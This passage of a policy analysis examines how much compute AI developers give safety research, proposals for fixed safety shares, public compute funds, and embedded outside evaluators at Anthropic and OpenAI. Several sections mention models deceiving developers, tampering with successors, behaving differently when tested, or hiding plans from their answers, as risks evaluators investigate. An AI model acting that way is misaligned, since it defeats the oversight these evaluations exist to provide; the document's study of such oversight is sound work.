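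Comparing companies requires matching methods, which do not yet exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics that developers could track as AI takes over more of their research. One is how compute is divided among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, running models for staff and running models for customers. Chan and colleagues think this is feasible because developers already track compute closely to control costs, and they suggest that software could classify jobs automatically. They warn that the results may not be comparable because companies organise their research differently.

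GovAI's compute metric would provide the base that Anthropic's percentages lack, because it includes compute used to serve customers. However, it has no category for safety, so training runs by safety researchers and capability researchers would both appear under training. A developer could adopt the metric and publish a detailed account of its compute without revealing how much its safety teams received. The most informative disclosure would divide each of GovAI's activities into safety, capability and mixed work, so that readers could decide for themselves how to count the mixed work.

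Safety work that depends on people is largely invisible in a compute figure. Anthropic makes this point itself: Business Today reports its caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Two other GovAI metrics would help. One is the number of researchers in each team, and the other is the share of research spending that goes to compute. With both, an outsider could estimate safety's share of all research spending as

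*S* = *kc* + (1 − *k*)*l*,

where *k* is the fraction of research spending that goes to compute, *c* is safety's share of the compute and *l* is its share of everything else, mainly salaries. Take a developer that spends 80% of its research budget on compute, and whose safety teams get 6% of the compute and 20% of the rest. Safety then receives 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 20% = 8.8% of research spending. If compute took only half of the budget, the answer would be 13%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a 6% share of compute is compatible with quite different levels of effort. Chan and colleagues add that outsiders can estimate headcounts from public sources such as LinkedIn, so this part of the calculation need not wait for the companies.

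Anthropic's 6% figure would be the same whether its safety researchers received all the compute they requested or only a third of it, so it does not show refused requests, the main complaint at OpenAI. None of the 14 GovAI metrics covers refused requests either. A developer could publish the percentage of requested compute that it granted to safety teams and to other teams, but this would understate unmet demand because researchers who expect a refusal stop asking.

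A share of compute also doesn't measure the quality of the research. A badly designed experiment on 1,000 chips adds more to the share than an important one on ten. What the research achieves depends, too, on how efficiently researchers use their chips. Partly for this reason, an employee of the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, preferred OpenAI's published perplexity figures to figures on compute alone, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures the progress in capability that a training run achieved, but safety research has no agreed equivalent.

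The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for publishing its perplexity figures and remarked that this was more than Anthropic had done. He may well be right about data for judging how fast models are improving, but Anthropic has published more about how it divides resources between safety and other work. No other developer seems to have released a comparable figure for safety's share. One likely reason, given by Chan and colleagues, is that data on compute use is highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. They note that many frontier developers stopped disclosing the compute behind their main training runs in 2024. They therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect trade secrets, but they would also hide a single developer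 that gave its safety teams far too few resources.

Someone independent would also have to check the numbers. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor metrics like these. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants every frontier developer to report its compute use regularly and have third-party auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this might work. The company would log each job's chips, hours, model, data and the person who started it, then give the job a weight as capability or other work. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures.

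An error of that size may be tolerable for Dean and Larsen, who want to confirm that a company has cut capability research from around two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if their 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the margin of error is larger than the 4.4% that Anthropic's safety research might be receiving, so an auditor could not tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or abandoned it.

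## Proposals to reserve a fixed share of compute for safety

OpenAI chose its own figure of 20% of compute for safety, and Anthropic's 6% was what its managers allocated during one week in July. Either company can lower its share without anyone's permission. Several researchers want to replace this discretion with a fixed minimum.

Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues made the best-known call for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, including interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, work on bias and defences against misuse. They gave no calculation to support the figure of one third.

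The request is for a share of spending, so salaries count towards it, but a developer that spends heavily enough on compute still cannot reach a third without giving safety more of that compute. The developer in the earlier example spends 80% of its research budget on compute and gives safety 6% of that compute. Even if it spent the other 20% of the budget entirely on safety, safety would receive only 0.8 × 6% + 20% = 24.8% of the total.

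### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out a more detailed plan. The group, which forecasts AI development, drew up its proposals in about a week in the summer of 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development.

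Under the plan, each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, meaning research whose code and results it publishes. It could also donate the safety compute to nonprofit safety groups. At most 5% would remain for capability research. The group offers these percentages as examples rather than firm recommendations.

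The customer minimum has a loophole, because a friendly customer could use a model to generate training data and send it back to the developer. Companies would therefore also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check both minimums.

The government would start the safety minimum at about 5%, a share low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability. It would raise the minimum once the rules seemed to produce more safety progress than capability progress. The AI Futures Project recommends pilots at 5–20% now. It is confident that the government should slow development sharply once AI can automate all software engineering. Its members' median forecasts put that automation between 2027 and 2030.

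The group would prefer a legal ceiling on each company's risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. But it thinks compute shares are easier to check and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional rule. If automated AI research passed a set risk threshold, government incentives would steer compute and talent away from the dangerous work and towards serving customers or making AI research safer. Such a rule places little burden on companies unless the danger arises, but they would then have to expand their safety research quickly.

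The minimum shares remain proposals. Gan notes that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets aside no compute for safety.

### Gan's model of who should pay

The AI Futures Project would take the extra safety compute from capability research and would not reduce customers' compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to determine when capability research is the cheaper source and when the compute should come from customers instead.

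He starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At these shares, which he calls full speed, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Its total compute doubles every six months.

During those 18 months, people could permanently lose control of the AI. The chance of this in any month, if it has not already happened, is

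hazard = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the risk of spending a month at a given level of capability, *k* is the risk of each step up in capability, and *v* is the speed at which capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves every later hazard. Slowing down exposes the world to *h* for longer but also gives *S* more time to grow. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

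Safety knowledge grows each month in proportion to

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%),

where *s* is the safety share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns from studying its own products, for example. The other half has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36%.

A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the developer. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them, so if customers pay for all the extra safety at a constant rate, their share *i* follows from

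√(*i* / 45%) = 1 − 0.115,

which gives *i* ≈ 35.2%. Customers give up 9.8 percentage points, and the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Capability research keeps its 50%, so every milestone arrives on time.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
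| Customers pay, two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays, constant share | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Customers lose the same amount in total under each of the last four rules. Front-loading, which means doing most of the safety research early, helps because early knowledge reduces all the later hazards. Customers also lose less from research done early, when models are weak and compute is scarce, than from research done later.

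The last row applies only if customers could never use more than 45% of the compute. Slowing capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the developer frees when the research is finished. The more of those chips customers could use, the more they would lose by waiting. If they could use all of them, which would bring their share to 95%, they would do better to give up some of their own compute for safety. If they could use none, they would do better if the compute came from capability research. The two options are equally good for customers if their share after the research ends is 63.5%.

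Capability research also becomes the better source of compute for safety when it already uses a large share, because losing one percentage point then delays it less. Gan puts this threshold at 64% of all compute. He identifies Anthropic as the lab that spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in the first half of 2026. He concludes that Anthropic should get compute for extra safety work by slowing capability research rather than rationing customers, though he concedes that its research share could be below 64%. The conclusion also depends on the period used, since the figure comparable to 73% was 62% in 2025.

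These probabilities follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, another of the group's example figures. The twelve-stage rule would reduce a full-speed risk of 25% to 13.8%, and a risk of 5% to 2.6%. His advice about who should pay does not change with the starting risk, so it deserves more weight than the probabilities. He also assumes the danger ends after the 18 months. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant safety share within the same limit on lost services leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

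The model's case for front-loading depends on another questionable assumption, that better AI makes capability research ten times faster by the end of the period but doesn't speed up safety research. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive before it could make sense to postpone it relative to serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when smarter AI can help with safety work. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, spending most of the safety compute in the early months could be a mistake.

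### Objections to a fixed share

A company with a safety quota to fill has an incentive to relabel product work as safety work. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart, so its proposal relies on requiring companies to publish the research they count toward the quota. A company that used its quota for capability research would pay for all the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors.

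Requiring companies to share their safety research is a clever answer, but they would also avoid using their newest methods in safety experiments for fear of leaking them. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and would let auditors rule on further requests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, states that competitors can often share safety research with little or no disadvantage. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, however, and experiments on unreleased models involve a lot of it. Some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, are also dangerous to publish. With enough exceptions, auditors would have to judge the purpose of the work after all. The AI Futures Project thinks this alternative could be about as good,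 provided that the auditors also estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights.

Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5% directly on capability, which would double the 5% its plan allows.

Gan tested 13 possibilities for how safety research works, to see how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing which was true. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed rule raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best choice by a regulator who knew. Where safety work does advance capability, the increase reached 5.9 points in his main case, because the regulator could reasonably have demanded more safety compute. The natural remedy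 is to adjust the minimum as auditors learn more, which is easier if a regulator sets the number than if a legislature writes it into law.

A fixed share can also become inadequate as a company grows. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide compute between safety and performance while racing one another. If a developer multiplies both amounts by *c*, its odds of not causing a disaster change by a factor of

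*c*^(*α* − *θβ*),

where *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5. Quadrupling the compute then multiplies the odds by 4^(−0.25), or about 0.71. The safety researchers have four times as many chips and the same share as before, but the company has become more dangerous. The values are only illustrative, and with *θ* below 1 the same growth would make the company safer.

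Safety teams may also be unable to use a large quota well. A company can reassign chips much faster than it can hire good researchers, so raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would at first give the same researchers five times as much compute. They might leave chips idle, or fill them with large experiments that answer no important question. Bengio and colleagues point out that, unlike capability, safety does not improve simply because a company uses more compute to train bigger models. Raising the minimum gradually would help, as would letting companies donate compute they cannot use. Publishing the research would expose poor work to criticism, although embarrassment is a fairly weak penalty.

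Spare compute for emergencies has to be available at short notice. A company could recover some of the cost by using the chips for jobs that it can stop within minutes, but someone who is not responsible for revenue would need the authority to stop those jobs.

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to demand. Product teams may object to losing 5% of their chips, but they object much more to a safety review that postpones a launch. A company could therefore fund a large safety team, take credit for it in public and never let its findings delay a product. Defenders of compute shares reply that a concession is worth having if the company gives up little and researchers gain a lot. Researchers with enough compute may also find methods that make delay unnecessary.

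Gan's results appear to support the defenders, since the customer-funded rules cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any milestone. But he assumes that safety knowledge reduces the hazard as soon as it exists. In a real company, somebody has to act on that knowledge, sometimes by holding back a model. A compute share is therefore worth accepting only if safety staff keep their say over releases. The history of OpenAI's promise also suggests that companies give up compute less readily than the critics suppose.

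### Compute held outside the companies

Even if the law set a minimum share of compute for safety, a company's managers would still control the chips. A government can avoid this problem by paying for compute elsewhere and letting someone else allocate it.

The UK's Alignment Project does this specifically for alignment research. At its launch in July 2025, it offered £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). By February 2026, the whole fund, including cash grants, had reached £27 million, with £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that leads the project, received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation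 board assessed the shortlist, and 60 projects won funding. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

The government had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. The project's funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, so it is not financially independent of the industry either.

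The fund is also tiny compared with the companies' own spending. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2.5 million an hour. The original £5 million in credits would have covered less than three hours of that spending. A 25% share for safety would have been worth about $1.4 billion that quarter.

A 2025 California law provides for a public cloud called CalCompute. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, describes a platform with its own hardware and support staff, if possible within the University of California. A 14-member consortium is supposed to deliver a plan by 1 January 2027, but the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money. In May 2026 the Coalition was still asking for that money and said the consortium could not form without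 it. The California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no report on file in August. CalCompute's size and the rules for allocating it won't be settled until there is a plan. Its aims are also much broader than safety, so safety researchers would have to compete with other users for time on it.

The National Science Foundation launched the US National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The foundation and its partner agencies review proposals and allocate computing time that government bodies and companies contribute. Like CalCompute, the resource is meant for AI research in general.

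Subsidised compute can do harm if it goes to companies that are racing one another. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy to one developer reduces the risk if it is large enough to put rivals out of contention, because the developer can then concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, even if the recipient is somewhat more careful than its rivals. Subsidising academics is less of a worry, because they are not trying to build the most powerful model. The finding is a reason to fund specific safety projects instead of giving AI companies credits and hoping they spend them on safety.

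None of these programmes can supply a developer's unreleased models or its private records of how it trained them. With enough credits, an academic can train a small model or study one that anybody can download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The Alignment Project also offers credits for querying commercial models, but researchers cannot inspect or retrain a model by querying it. The UK AI Security Institute advertises priority access to leading models for its own staff but does not list it among the benefits for grant recipients. Public compute is therefore most useful for basic research and for checking published results, while testing an unreleased model still requires the developer's permission.

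## Time and access for safety testers

Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Two years later, some testers had less than a week with o3, a newer model. Because a developer sets the terms for its testers, it can cut their time without disclosing it.

### From months to days

An earlier complaint concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressed to finish new tests for catastrophic risks within a week to meet a launch date executives had already chosen. One insider complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team thought a week had been enough but agreed that the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that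 the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI denied that testing had become worse, saying it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both newspapers relied mainly on unnamed people, but OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter.

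OpenAI could well be right about tests that already exist, since a computer can run and score thousands of questions overnight. Finding a danger that nobody has thought of takes longer. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Suppose, for illustration, that testers find a hidden danger at a constant rate and take 60 days on average. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60).

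| Time with the model | Chance of finding the danger |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 21 days | 30% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 180 days | 95% |

Automation would have to make these testers almost 26 times as fast for them to do in a week what once took six months. That is plausible for a fixed list of questions but much less plausible for open-ended searching, although AI agents may speed that up too.

### What outside testers received

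OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation", a fair description of the risk when a company tests a product it is about to sell. How much protection it gives depends on the terms. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a launch. One answered more than three weeks and another more than two. Since the question asked for the longest access, these companies' other evaluators presumably had less.

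Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that giving testers more weeks with a finished model would solve only part of the problem. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, points out that companies use new models internally long before releasing them. An outside tester who arrives just before the launch has missed the period in which a model could have tampered with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be the kind of evaluator it recommends, but its point about internal use is sound regardless.

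Access improved after 2025, at least for the nonprofit evaluation group METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic provided its draft with and without redactions, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw reasoning traces, the unedited working notes that a model writes before it answers. A tester may find a plan in these notes that the model leaves out of its answer.

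The exercise covered four weeks and concerned agents already in use inside the companies, so it did not depend on a launch date. METR (2026) also lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and several weeks that a METR researcher spent inside Anthropic.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring agents under tighter terms. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but they had company escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

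Readers can allow for a gap only if the evaluators disclose it. METR's report on the four developers, by contrast, opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI was one of those four, so it had accepted more openness a few months earlier. METR and Redwood expected the same openness again.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

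In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might automate scientific research, including AI research, fast enough to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Based on this and three other ratings, the company concluded that continuing to develop and sell AI would do society more good than harm. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this.

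Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

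That answer cannot support a rating of "very low". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It noted, however, that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk.

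The wording may have pushed in the same direction. Staff learned from the title and first line that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR treated these as minor issues, but they illustrate how a company can bias its own risk assessment without anybody lying, since the employees who write and answer such a survey know which result would be convenient.

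METR also found that Anthropic's argument had considered whether AI could take over research completely but had overlooked that progress could become dangerously fast well before that. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use could not have existed when Anthropic released the model. The rating may have been correct at release, but Anthropic's published argument for it was too weak.

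The review has two versions, which differ on whether Anthropic presented its evidence properly. In the original, METR criticised the presentation because Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer as a negative one. In the updated version, METR found the presentation adequate, assuming Anthropic would correct the count. METR objected to the reasoning in both versions, and it advises readers to use the original.

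The review began on 6 March, and METR delivered both versions on 27 April. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information. Anthropic could also veto publication of either version for any reason, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It used neither power. METR wanted later agreements to allow only redactions, and it obtained such an agreement in October.

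Some of Anthropic's other practices also moved toward METR's recommendations. METR had suggested that Anthropic report earlier signs of automation, such as its spending on inputs to AI research. In September Anthropic published its figures on automated research and compute, though the review may not have influenced that decision.

The next Risk Report, in August, took longer to get an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that Anthropic's oversight trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. By October, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

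### The promise of employee-like access

Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in "We Must Pace the Frontier", his 12 September 2026 essay calling on developers to slow down together. Each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, continuing access similar to an employee's (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

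Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is useful but flattering, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Anthropic has conceded that the comparison is imperfect.

The two companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei wanted them to release their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring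 anyone from being embedded at two developers at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators at first. The fear of leaks is reasonable, because a rival would pay a great deal to know how Anthropic trains its models. But evaluators may need the same information to judge whether a model is dangerous.

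Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted text.

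Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six independent evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. In return, METR must keep the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the model architecture because METR may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason.

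Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR had reached the top tier by October. Anthropic was also working out terms with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

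Access of this kind could settle questions that published figures leave open. An evaluator inside Anthropic could look at how staff sorted compute into safety and capability work, and ask safety researchers how often managers had refused them chips. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information that the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish in full and therefore wants evaluators to examine. It is not yet clear whether METR will use its access to study budgets.

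### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research group that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI promised access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation required.

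Apollo is to test four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

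Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which will also receive the complete findings. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

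| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models undermining control | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models and periods; approved employees | A handful of models and selected tests |
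| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge | Redactions; restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The restriction on employees' statements could be serious. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that managers had skipped a test to meet a launch date, Apollo could look for records of the decision. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

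METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

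In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

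Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, gave a harsher account, which thezvi quotes. He said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. A dismissed employee may bear a grudge, but the terms Transluce published support his main point, that OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised.

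Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. That information is probably the most valuable item in any of the pilots for a study of commercial pressure, because a company can run excellent tests and still release a model on the date it had already chosen.

By early December 2026, METR's team had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks and Transluce was due to start at OpenAI. Even if Apollo's four months began on the day of the announcement, they would run until mid-March. So it is too early to tell how either company responds when an embedded evaluator wants to publish something damaging.

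### The testers' own interests

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Equity is the easiest to rule out because a person either owns shares or doesn't, but dependence is harder to avoid when one company owns the only copy of the model the evaluator studies.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may evaluate them. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose its access, and there are few other developers to evaluate. Four companies took part in METR's exercise in early 2026, so losing access to one would have removed a quarter of the companies it covered. This risk could influence how an evaluator words a report even if no one makes a threat.

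Several of the payments are in kind. METR has accepted compute credits from developers. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI pays for compute and supplies the devices and workspace. Some of this support is unavoidable, since it would be unreasonable to expect a nonprofit to pay a developer to test its models. But it gives the developer control over how much testing the evaluator can do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators receive too few resources.

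The prospect of a future deal can create a conflict of interest even when no money has changed hands. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a company that knows a client might buy it for billions has a reason to stay on good terms with that client. Individual evaluators may also hope to get a job with the client.

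Evaluators and developers also share friends and, as Mills reported, funders. A nonprofit that refuses the developers' money could still depend on a donor who owns shares in one of them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre alongside some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict.

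Gyges is right that METR would struggle to meet an accountant's standard of independence. But accountancy is a large profession, so a company can find an auditor who has never met its staff. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, and many of them learned how by working at or with the companies that build such models. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool.

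METR criticised Anthropic at length in its review of the Risk Report, even though Anthropic held a veto. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of METR's independence, but a sceptic could answer that METR still endorsed the conclusion Anthropic cared about. A case in which METR's finding required the company to delay a product would be a better test.

### Auditing rules and fixed pay

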